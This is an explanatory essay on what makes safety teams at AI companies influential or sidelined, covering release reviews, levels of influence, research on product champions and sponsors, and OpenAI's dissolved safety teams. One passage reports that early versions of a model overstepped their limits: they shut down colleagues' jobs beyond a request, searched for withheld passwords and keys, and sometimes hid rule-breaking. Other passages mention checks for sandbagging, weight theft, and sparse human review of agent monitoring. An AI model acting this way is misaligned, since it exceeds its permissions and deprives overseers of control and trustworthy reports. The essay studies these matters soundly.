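# What Makes Internal Safety Teams at AI Companies Influential or Sidelined

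## What do safety teams do, and what counts as influence?

Safety teams at companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, work mainly to find, measure or reduce the harm those models could do. The companies earn their money by releasing models, and safety teams rarely make the final decision about what to release. They report their findings to executives, who weigh them against launch dates, customers and competitors. Some safety teams have kept a finished model off the market, while executives have overruled others or disbanded them and moved their members to other departments. Why some teams prevail is a question about organizations as much as about AI, so older research on how companies treat inventors, new products and risk managers is relevant.

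### The main kinds of team

Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, and how to train it to do so. They deliver training methods and measurements. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of the model's behavior during training and use, and adversarial audits, which are deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

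Teams that test for dangerous capabilities study what a model could do by itself or help someone do. For example, they test whether a person with basic scientific training could use it to make a known chemical weapon, or whether it can find and exploit a software flaw that nobody has reported. The company compares the results with thresholds it set beforehand. Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team (a red team attacks its own side's system to find weak points), and OpenAI has a team called Preparedness. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, OpenAI put that new team in charge of its work against catastrophic risk, including research and monitoring.

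Safeguards teams build the protections around a model: classifiers that block dangerous requests, rules on who gets access, and systems that spot abusive accounts. They also test models. Anthropic's Safeguards team, for example, works with outside experts to test models on the topics in the company's usage policy, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*.

Responsible-AI teams are the older type and were common in large technology companies before chatbots. They look for unfair treatment of groups, privacy breaches and offensive output, and write review procedures and guidelines for product staff. Policy and mission teams write the company's rules, deal with governments and advise leaders on whether the company's conduct fits its stated purpose. They mostly produce documents, so their effect depends heavily on whether anyone with power reads those documents.

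These groups overlap, and their names change often. One review can involve several of them, as happened with one model.

### From training to release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave an unusually full account of one model's path in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the report a company publishes alongside a model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards.

A safety team can first act before there is any model to test, when the company decides how much risk it will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls this stage risk planning and places it before identifying, analyzing, evaluating and mitigating risks. AI companies record much of this planning in a safety framework, a set of published rules on which tests a model must pass and which safeguards it needs. Someone who writes a threshold into that framework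 can influence a launch a year later, even if they take no part in discussions about the launch.

Next, during training, Anthropic tests "snapshots" of a model, and early ones suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. A safety team can use such results to change the training, as Anthropic did at several points after seeing bad behavior. It can also ask for a halt. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. A month earlier, SecurityWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* that OpenAI had stopped such training for two weeks on models meant for release.

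With earlier models, Anthropic had let its staff use a snapshot as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. With Mythos Preview, it first limited use to a small group for 24 hours, while people from alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. They combined their findings into a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the restriction. Internal use began on February 24.

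The reviewers recommended going ahead, but they did not foresee the worst of what followed. In monitored use afterwards, Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. One version, asked to end a single test job, shut down everyone's similar jobs as well. Others searched for passwords and access keys that staff had deliberately withheld, and in rare cases tried to hide that they had broken a rule. Anthropic concluded that the short review window had led testers to focus on blatant failures, and that they had not tested the model enough in long working sessions. The case suggests that a safety team's influence is not a reliable measure of safety, because the reviewers had a real checkpoint and leaders acted on their advice, but the advice was too optimistic.

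The formal risk assessment is broader. Specialists test several snapshots of the model, run trials to measure how much it helps people with a harmful task, bring in outside testers, write up their findings and collect comments from colleagues. The findings and comments then go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes the final judgment of risk under Anthropic's framework. For Mythos Preview, the conclusion was that catastrophic risk remained low.

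Even so, Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the company gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic said explicitly that its framework had not required this restriction. The tightest restriction on the model therefore came from a judgment outside the formal rules. Anthropic wrote "we decided", which does not identify who inside the company pressed for it.

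A safety team still has work after release, when new evidence can reopen decisions that seemed final. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the testing organization METR, lists testing after deployment among the features these policies share. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff watch for incidents, trace their causes and add safeguards. OpenAI also treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

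### Use inside the company

The 24-hour gate applied to access by Anthropic's own employees, which few outsiders would have called a release months earlier. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. They expected companies to run their most advanced systems internally first, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers is worth most to the company that has it, and a lead gained that way could grow. They also found that governance of such use appeared to be absent. Company answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) are consistent with this account. Asked whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal use, one company answered "after". Another answered "partial", and said that outside tests for scheming,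 situational awareness and cyberattack skills had come first.

The scale has changed since then. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) presents figures collected from the companies. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

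A model used internally could do serious damage without ever reaching a customer. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic judged that the main forms of misalignment it considered were less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through its own use. Anthropic and OpenAI both now treat internal access as something to grant or withdraw. OpenAI's governance framework allows it to approve a model for "continued development and internal use" once the remaining risk is acceptable. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods, then paused its use after it behaved in ways the existing tests had not caught. The company restored limited access after building new tests and monitoring. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was setting out separate safeguards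 for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

A release decision is therefore a decision about whether, and on what conditions, to make a model available to the public or to the company's own staff and agents. Because internal use counts, a safety team that first sees a model a few weeks before the public launch may arrive after the period of greatest risk. An internal release also has no public announcement that the team could delay, and the people who want the tool are the team's own colleagues. Whatever agents now do, Pistillo and colleagues found that senior people, such as scaling officers, chief scientists, chief executives and committees, still make the consequential yes-or-no decisions. A safety team therefore has to influence them to affect a release.

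### Four levels of influence

Two weeks before a launch, testers at Corvane, a hypothetical company, find that its new model can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's network.

At the lowest level of influence, the company only informs the safety team about a launch. Corvane's launch manager sends the testers the date and a draft of the announcement. The testers post their finding in a shared channel, but nobody with a say over the launch has to read it.

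A safety team can be consulted without influencing the decision. For example, the head of testing might present a finding to executives, who ask good questions but still launch the model unchanged and on schedule.

Setting conditions means the launch goes ahead with changes. Corvane launches only after the testers confirm that a new filter blocks requests for help with intrusion, and it gives the unfiltered version only to security firms it has vetted.

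The last level is stopping the release. For example, the testers get past every filter they try, the testing lead objects, and the company does not release the model.

Real cases exist at the upper levels of influence, where a release is made conditional or stopped. As an example of a conditional release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. The general public gets the one with stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and vetted users can get the other. As an example of a stopped release, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short on safety.

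An outcome like this is weaker evidence of a team's influence than it looks. Influence is the difference the team made, and executives may have wanted the same thing for their own reasons, such as fear of a lawsuit or a model that was selling poorly in trials. Formal rank can also mislead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. The group's role is formally advisory, but it effectively sets conditions if leaders accept every recommendation and not just those that are easy to adopt. Conversely, a team may have less influence than its stop authority, the formal power to halt a release or a training run, suggests. A team that has never used this power may be timid, or may be so respected that nobody brings it a model it would refuse.

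### Indirect signs

Outsiders seldom see the meeting where a launch changed, so they look at things that are easier to count.

Computing budget is one sign of influence, since safety research needs the same scarce chips as the company's other work. But a team may not receive the share it was promised, and "safety" can cover many kinds of work, including some that also improves the product, such as making a model follow instructions better. A team can also have all the chips it wants for long-term research and still have no part in the next launch.

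Headcount has a similar weakness, because a company can raise it by reclassifying content moderators or security engineers as safety staff. A team of twenty that sends its test results directly to the chief executive may also influence more decisions than a team of two hundred that learns of a launch from the announcement.

The reporting line looks more solid but is ambiguous in a different way. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Such a merger may include safety staff in discussions about model design, or it may put them under a manager whose first duty is to finish the model, and the organization chart would look the same either way.

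It can be hard to establish even whether a team still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness that same month, but OpenAI says the team remains. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes the disagreement. Resolving it would not settle the question of influence, because a team can keep its name after losing its access, and the members of a dissolved team can take their tests and habits into the groups that build the product.

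### What reaches the public

The public evidence is skewed toward resignations and team closures, which reporters cover because they come with a name, a date and often an angry post. Stan's article placed Heidecke's exit in "a long line" of them. Nobody outside the company hears about it when a tester persuades a product manager to delay one feature by nine days. Conditions on a release are probably the most common form of influence and among the least visible. Counting news stories will therefore make safety teams look weaker than they are, at least in companies where this less visible work goes well.

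Companies, by contrast, have reason to publicize their caution. It appeals to customers, regulators and recruits, and a warning that a model is dangerous also implies to buyers that it is powerful. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the leading AI companies "lousy messengers" on safety, though he thinks it would be foolish to ignore them. That seems right, and it applies to good news as well as warnings. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. One of them, Fazl Barez of Oxford, objected that such choices should not rest solely on a company's voluntary process, and another, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

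Even the fuller disclosures are incomplete. Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its alignment risk update on Mythos Preview, citing misuse and commercial secrets, and showed the missing text to an internal Stress-Testing Team. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company's August 2026 report for including alarming details that Anthropic had no duty to reveal. His praise assumed that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

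Former employees' accounts have their own slant. People who leave in protest have lost an argument, and they may know little of what happened after they left. Those who stayed and won usually cannot talk about it. The following sections therefore name the source of each disputed account, include the company's reply, and leave the dispute open where no document settles it. They give more weight to statements against the speaker's own interest, such as Anthropic's admission that its review missed the worst behavior, or a departing critic's praise for former colleagues.

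## What does research on product champions and sponsors show?

Researchers have studied since the 1960s why companies take up some employees' ideas and drop others. Most of their cases are industrial products, and the best-known studies are decades older than today's AI models. But a safety researcher with an alarming test result is in a similar position to an engineer with an invention, because both know something that senior managers do not and cannot act on it alone.

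### Where the idea of the champion came from

Donald Schön, an American philosopher who wrote about how organizations learn, introduced the concept of the champion in his Harvard Business Review article *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963). He asked why inventors had such trouble selling truly new products to the US military, and why companies resisted them too. He concluded that a radical idea dies unless someone, not necessarily the inventor, adopts it as a personal cause. In their research review *Product Champion Who Makes the Implementation of Innovative Ideas*, Fujii, Kou and Nakamura describe Schön's champion as someone who has standing in the company, knows how to use its informal relationships, and has influence beyond one department. Later definitions added that champions risk their position or reputation for the idea.

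Large companies use rules and procedures to keep routine work efficient, and a new idea usually conflicts with some of them. Scott Shane, a management researcher who surveyed employees in many countries in the 1990s, therefore described championing partly as rule-bending. In his account, champions get inventors some freedom from company procedures, loosen supervision of how inventors use resources, and protect them from interference by the hierarchy. Safety teams more often want colleagues to follow a procedure than to escape one, so their resemblance to these champions is imperfect.

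In *The Role of Champion in Product Innovation* (1974), Alok Chakrabarti studied 45 attempts to develop products from NASA technology, some more successful than others. He concluded that a champion needs technical competence, knowledge of the company and the market, drive, and political sense. The main problem he found was isolation. Champions felt unappreciated, and some worried that they were turning into egomaniacs who did nothing but criticize and educate the people around them. Many safety researchers have probably felt similarly isolated.

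*Interorganizational transfer of technology* (Chakrabarti and Rubenstein, 1976), a larger study of NASA technology, covered 73 cases in 65 organizations and separated new products from new processes (new ways of making or doing something). Support from top management mattered most to the success of products, while technical and economic factors mattered most for processes.

In 1990, Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins compared 25 champions with 25 similar people, matched in pairs, who had not championed anything. The champions took more risks, were more innovative, made more attempts to influence people, and used a wider range of tactics to do so. This design is good for describing champions, but it cannot show whether their projects turned out better than others.

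Later work has added more description than explanation. *Enabling Innovation Champions in Organizations*, by Reibenspiess, Drechsler and colleagues, reviewed 85 articles and found no agreed definition of a champion. Some researchers exclude managers, while others look for champions near the top of the hierarchy. The articles credit champions with 56 traits, 26 skills and 11 kinds of knowledge. Creativity and enthusiasm for new technology come up most often, in 20 articles each. Hardly anyone had studied unattractive traits such as narcissism. The long, mostly flattering list of traits suggests that researchers admired their subjects and had not worked out which traits matter.

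### Why a champion needs a sponsor

A project needs more than an enthusiastic champion, and much of the research is about the other people involved. In 1981 Edward Roberts and Alan Fusfeld named five roles. An idea generator has the idea, a champion pushes it, a project leader runs the work, a gatekeeper brings in information from outside, and a sponsor provides protection and resources from higher up. Kim and Shim (2004) note in *Critical role structures in technological innovation process in Korea* that one person can fill several of these roles, and that the importance of each role changes as a project moves from idea to market.

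The German researcher Eberhard Witte had proposed a simpler scheme in 1973, based on two barriers to new ideas. Some people resist an idea because they do not understand it, and an expert promotor with technical knowledge can explain it to them. Others understand the idea but still do not want it, perhaps because it threatens their work. More explanation will not persuade them, so the idea needs a power promotor, whose rank is high enough to overcome or contain the opposition. Witte studied 233 cases of companies deciding whether to acquire their first computers. Kim and Shim report that 37% of the cases had both an expert and a power promotor, and 21% had no promotor. The process went best when the two promotors worked closely together.

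Witte's distinction applies well to the testers at the hypothetical Corvane and their finding about the hospital network. If executives do not know about the finding, or do not understand how little skill an intruder would need, a good demonstration may be enough. If they know and want to launch anyway because a competitor is about to, a second demonstration will probably achieve nothing, and the testers need someone with the rank to argue that the launch should wait.

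Other studies had similar findings. Project SAPPHO, a British comparison of successful and failed innovations in the 1970s, found that having a product champion helped, but that differences in the senior person responsible for the project as a business better explained which innovations succeeded. The power and status of the executive behind the project also mattered. Jürgen Hauschildt and Edgar Kirchmann studied 133 product innovations in German plant construction and engineering, and found the best results where three different people acted as expert, power promotor and process promotor. The process promotor knows the organization and can connect the other two. At Corvane, this might be a program manager who knows that the real decision is made at a Tuesday meeting the testers aren't invited to.

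In Kim and Shim's own survey of 91 Korean projects, those with more specialized roles had better information, resources and support inside the company, which seemed to lead to more technical and commercial success. Kim and Shim also expected large companies to need more separate roles than small ones, because an idea has to pass through more layers. That would apply to AI companies that have grown quickly, where a researcher who once talked to the chief executive every day may now be four levels down.

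Sometimes one person is both champion and sponsor. In *Raising Radicals*, Day (1994) studied 136 new ventures inside large American companies. She found that innovative ventures came from the top as well as from champions at the bottom, where the most innovative ones were usually thought to start. Her preliminary results suggested that top managers become champions when a venture is expensive and visible, or takes the company in a new strategic direction. One person tended to fill both roles when an idea was highly uncertain but not driven by technology. Combining the roles removes much of the need for persuasion, but if that person leaves, the venture loses both its champion and its sponsor. OpenAI's Superalignment team had this kind of arrangement, with the company's chief scientist as co-lead.

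### Selling an issue to senior managers

A safety team often has a problem to raise rather than a product or invention to offer. In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford used the term "issue selling" for getting senior managers to pay attention to a problem and act on it. They started from the premise that senior managers have too many issues to attend to, so the people below them influence strategy through which issues they raise and how they raise them. A seller chooses how to describe the issue, what to connect it with, and whether to raise it publicly or privately, alone or with allies. These choices put the seller's credibility at risk, because managers may stop listening after several false alarms.

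The 1993 article was theoretical, but for *Moves That Matter* (2001), Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues collected accounts from hospital staff who had tried to sell issues. The staff thought it helped to link an issue to goals that leaders already had, involve other people early and choose the right moment. They also thought these moves worked only for people who knew who made the decisions and which arguments persuaded people there. The advice is plausible, but it rests on the staff's own explanations of why they succeeded or failed.

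The kind of problem a project addresses also affects its success. William Souder and Chakrabarti, in *Industrial Innovations* (1979), studied 116 projects at 18 sites and found that threats to a company's existing products or markets strongly spurred success when they were immediate. Even then, projects that began with a threat often lacked urgency because technical and commercial staff communicated badly. Safety teams have a harder task because many of the harms they worry about are uncertain, some way off, and would fall on people outside the company.

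Safety teams can translate the harm into terms that executives already use. Klaus Brockhoff and Chakrabarti gave research directors similar advice about budgets in *Take a proactive approach to negotiating your R&D budget* (1997), suggesting that they develop measures like the ones other departments use. But translation can change what managers think they have to fix. If Corvane's testers present the hospital problem as a danger to the company's reputation, executives can take it seriously and reasonably respond by preparing a press statement, which makes the hospital no safer.

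### Do champions improve results, or only keep projects alive?

Markham (2000), in *Corporate Championing and Antagonism as Forms of Political Behavior*, studied support for and opposition to research and development projects. He found that champions obtained resources and protected their projects from termination, but were just as likely to support projects that performed badly as projects that performed well. The champions worked in general management, marketing, production and customer service. Research staff saw them as political because they favored projects that suited the company's business interests over projects that suited its technology.

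This can be true even though many studies link champions with success. Suppose a company has 100 projects, half of them good, and champions back 25 of the good ones and 25 of the bad ones. Managers cancel 20% of the projects with champions and 60% of the rest, good and bad alike. The company then launches 40 products with champions, 20 of them good, and 20 without, 10 of them good. A study of the 30 successes would find a champion behind two-thirds of them. Yet half of the launched products in each group are good, because champions made projects more likely to survive but didn't affect whether the surviving ones were good.

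Hindsight also distorts the findings when researchers ask people to name the champion after the result is known. Colleagues may remember someone who pushed for a failed product as merely stubborn, even if that person pushed as hard as the champion of a successful one. Practitioners' advice can have the same flaw. PMI's *Project champions in the context of socio-political issues of project management* includes the claim that in successful projects "there is always a champion", which shows little unless failed projects lack one. By contrast, *From cold fusion to cold storage* (2020) compares two failed scientific megaprojects and attributes their failure to their champions.

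Studies also define success differently. Fujii and colleagues point out that Schön and Chakrabarti treated an innovation as successful if the company carried it out, which means a champion who forced through a bad product would count as successful. Later researchers looked at company profits and then at project performance, but did not agree on how to measure it.

A better method is to identify the champions first and then track how their teams perform. *Effects of Champion Behavior, Team Potency, and External Communication Activities* followed 41 product innovations in 13 organizations and used measures of the champions' behavior to predict their teams' performance over a year.

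Champions may also avoid the hard cases. Bertels, Mithani and colleagues (2020), in *Corporate Champions of Early-Stage Project Proposals and the Institutionalisation of Organisational Inertia*, studied proposals that executive MBA students made at 78 large organizations. Champions gave weaker support to proposals that were likely to meet resistance, which made them even less likely to get their first funding. In Schön's account, these are the ideas champions should rescue. The two accounts may describe different stages, since most earlier research began with projects that already had money and so missed the ideas that nobody wanted to defend.

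### What happens to people who oppose a project

Markham used the word "antagonists" for people who try to weaken or end a project, and described their role as "friendly opposition". He found that antagonists seemed to react to the presence of champions. They did not appear to affect a project's resources or whether it was terminated.

This is discouraging for a safety team that objects to a launch, but the evidence is thin. Fujii and colleagues report that an earlier study of 213 projects, by Markham and two colleagues, found almost nothing about antagonists. Selection is also a problem. If opponents mostly speak up when a project has a strong champion, they will mostly oppose projects that are hard to stop. Their opposition could then have some effect and still leave those projects no more likely to end than others.

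Opposition may also be most effective before there is a project for researchers to study. Bertels and colleagues found that proposals suffered when they were merely likely to meet resistance. An opponent can therefore affect a proposal just by being expected to object. This may be how a respected safety team influences what developers build even if it never uses its authority to stop a project.

Opposition can also improve a proposal. In *The Strategic Importance of Top Management Resistance*, Friesl and Kwon discuss the argument that senior managers who resist a proposal from below can sometimes help change happen, and they reexamine the historian Alfred Chandler's account of how the chemical company DuPont reorganized itself. Executives who send a safety team away to find stronger evidence may help it in a similar way, but only if the team has time to come back before the launch.

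### A safety method and a safety objection

Champions usually want a company to do something new. A safety team sometimes wants this too, but sometimes it wants the company to wait, and the research has different implications for each case.

The champion studies apply fairly directly to safety methods that also improve the product, such as learning from human feedback, which companies adopted partly because it made models more useful. Such a method has users who gain from it, and a product group can try it on one model before anyone commits to more. Since a training method is a process, Chakrabarti and Rubenstein's results suggest that its success will depend more on cost and performance than on support from top management. Markham's findings suggest that the champion who matters may well be a product manager who likes the results and has no particular interest in safety.

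Wide adoption would still not show that the method reduces harm. If champions back good and bad projects equally, a company can keep a popular safety measure for years because an influential person likes it. A method can also survive because it serves the business, even as its effect on safety fades with changes in the models. Someone has to keep measuring that effect, but this work has far fewer natural supporters than the method itself.

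An objection to a launch is much harder to champion. According to *Political Behavior in Product Development*, champions convince managers that a project has an attractive payoff. When a delay succeeds, nothing happens, and nobody can tell afterwards whether anything would have happened without it. The drawbacks of delay are real and easy to see. *Speeding up the pace of new product development* (Kessler and Chakrabarti, 1999) found in 75 projects at 10 large firms that frequent product testing slowed development, while clear time goals sped it up. The launch also has a budget, a date, and its own champions and sponsors, and the safety team opposing it is what Markham calls an antagonist.

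A safety team can make an objection easier to support by turning it into a proposal. When Corvane's testers ask for a filter against intrusion requests, an engineer has something to build, an executive has something to announce, and the launch manager has a launch date again. This is probably the best tactic the research offers, but it has a serious limit for safety work because there may be no filter that works. A team that has learned to bring only solutions could find it hard to report a danger it can't solve.

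The analogy with antagonists may also understate what safety teams can do. Markham's abstract describes political roles but does not mention opponents with a formal veto. A safety team that can point to a published threshold, or to an executive who must approve the launch, does not have to win the argument again each time. The innovation literature does not contain evidence on how much these powers help in practice.

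### What the company record should show if this is right

A fair test of whether sponsors help safety teams at AI companies has to identify each sponsor from evidence dated before the decision, such as a budget, a reporting line or a public commitment. Otherwise, it is easy to call someone a sponsor just because their team did well. The test also has to include teams that had a sponsor and lost anyway.

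With that precaution, safety methods that improve the product should spread through a company with little pressure from senior leaders. Methods that only reduce a rare harm, and that slow the model down or make it refuse more requests, should need a senior backer. If one of these methods spread widely without such a backer, that would count against the prediction.

We would expect safety teams' objections to lead to conditions on a launch far more often than to its cancellation. When a company holds back an important model, we would expect to find that a senior executive had taken up the cause or that a rule was already in place. This follows partly from Day's finding that top managers become champions when a venture is expensive and visible, since holding back a flagship model is both. The prediction would be wrong if safety teams with neither a sponsor nor formal power had repeatedly stopped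 launches by argument alone.

Better evidence should change executives' decisions if they did not understand the danger, but it should have little effect if they understood it and had other reasons to go ahead. Memos and testimony can sometimes show whether they understood it. Witte's distinction between these two cases would be less useful than it seems if leaders who had knowingly accepted a risk changed their minds after seeing another round of tests, without new pressure from colleagues, customers or governments.

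A team that helps set thresholds before training begins should also affect more launches than an equally capable team that objects two weeks before the announcement. Outsiders can't easily check this, but they can compare published changes to companies' safety frameworks with later releases.

If sponsorship matters, a team that depends on one sponsor should lose staff, computing power or access soon after that person leaves, even if its work is as good as before. A team with several senior supporters, or with a budget and powers written into the company's rules, should lose less. If both teams decline equally, sponsorship is probably not the cause, and a change in the company's strategy would be a better explanation.

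## What happens to a team when its leader or sponsor goes?

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which existed from July 2023 to May 2024, is the best-known case of a safety team that lost its sponsor. It is also a fair test of whether sponsors matter, because OpenAI named the senior person behind the team when announcing it.

### How OpenAI set up Superalignment

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave its new team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. Researchers would use AI models to help people judge work too difficult to check unaided, and would automatically search models for bad behavior and worrying internal workings. They would also deliberately train misaligned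 models to test whether their methods could detect the misalignment.

This plan needed a great many GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) that AI researchers are easier to add than human ones because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs". He also called the subject "a wide open research problem".

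Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment, and most of his earlier team joined the new one, according to his post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Sutskever was an OpenAI co-founder, its chief scientist and a member of the nonprofit board that controlled the company. He made superintelligence alignment his main research interest, so he was a researcher on the team who also had the rank to get it what it needed.

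OpenAI also promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This could amount to much less than a fifth of the company's computing power over those years, because the 20% applied only to what it had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units. The pledge might then cover 20 units in total, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the company were using 400 units a year by the third year, those 5 units would be little more than 1% of the total.

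One person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth. Under the last reading, nobody could have shown before the summer of 2026 that OpenAI had broken the pledge. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem and expected "many teams" to contribute, although Kahn and many others took it as a promise to the Superalignment team.

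### The November 2023 board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever voted for the removal, and the board chose him to tell Altman.

Some of the board's reasons came out in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Former director Natasha McCauley testified that the board had been worried about lies and resistance to oversight, and had "real doubts" about what Altman told it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time of the crisis, testified that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). According to the journalist Karen Hao, Sutskever had said in 2023 that Altman should not be the one with "the finger on the button for AGI" (Fortune, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means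 AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026).

The firing failed because OpenAI's staff rebelled against it. Sutskever wrote publicly that he "deeply regretted" his part, Altman returned, and Sutskever and several other directors who had acted against him left the board. Sutskever remained an employee until the following May but never came back to work. Some press reports said he led Superalignment remotely during those months, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to the team's work.

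### The refused requests

OpenAI revised each team's share of its computing power every quarter. Between revisions, researchers with a new project could ask for extra "flex" compute. About six people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that the team's regular share never came near 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Murati and others helped make the decisions.

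The team still published research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a system smarter than they are. But one source said the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's problems getting computing power began. Five said that access got worse after the board crisis. One said that the team had been short of computing power from the start, while Sutskever was still chief scientist and on the board. These accounts could both be true if an existing shortage got worse, but they differ on how much Sutskever's fall mattered.

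All of this comes from anonymous sources, mostly sympathetic to the team, who feared for their jobs or for shares they could lose under OpenAI's exit agreements. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions. No public document shows how much computing power the team asked for or received.

### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, that it had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But in a closing message that Fortune (2024) reproduced, he told his colleagues he believed they could change the company's culture and was counting on them.

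Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep growing with "the stakes of each new model". They described an approach of rigorous testing, close feedback and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read this as a shift from theorizing about future models to testing those under development. Altman and Brockman did not address the complaint about computing power.

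OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was ending the team and reassigning them within the company. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it was folding them into its research arm rather than keeping them "cloistered". Holmes saw some merit in the idea but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

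In August 2024, Fortune (2024) listed eight safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman, though not all of them had belonged to Superalignment. By then about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, according to a later Fortune (2024) article. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after resigning. In a post quoted in *The Breaking Point* (2025), he said his new team would work on supervising AI that is hard to check, on weaker models supervising stronger ones, and on automated alignment research. These had been central to the Superalignment plan, so a competitor was now pursuing much of its agenda.

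### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Five months later, OpenAI closed another team as its leader left. The AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, saying he wanted to work with fewer constraints. He also said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI. He announced his departure and the team's closure at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the team closed because he was leaving or he left partly because it was closing.

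AGI Readiness's economic researchers moved as a group to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the company reassigned the rest of the team, Quartz reported. Some projects went to a new team called Mission Alignment, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*. Rosie Campbell, a member of AGI Readiness, testified in the Musk trial that OpenAI had let staff look for other jobs inside the company. She left because she found none that would let her focus on the work she cared about.

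The economists and Campbell lost the same leader at the same time, but the economists had a senior executive ready to take them on. That fits the idea that a team needs a sponsor more than it needs a particular leader. But the economists may also have fared better because economic research is useful to a company that sells AI to businesses, and is less likely than Campbell's work to end in advice the company would dislike.

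OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. Altman announced it on September 25, 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving, and put Joshua Achiam, a longtime safety researcher, in charge. Its job was to promote the company's stated mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist".

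Mission Alignment does not fit the simplest version of the sponsor theory. Achiam was still at OpenAI when the team ended, and so was Altman, the most senior person publicly associated with it. Altman may never really have been its sponsor, since a chief executive can announce a team and then give it little attention. But that judgment relies on hindsight, so the case should count against the theory, or at least not for it.

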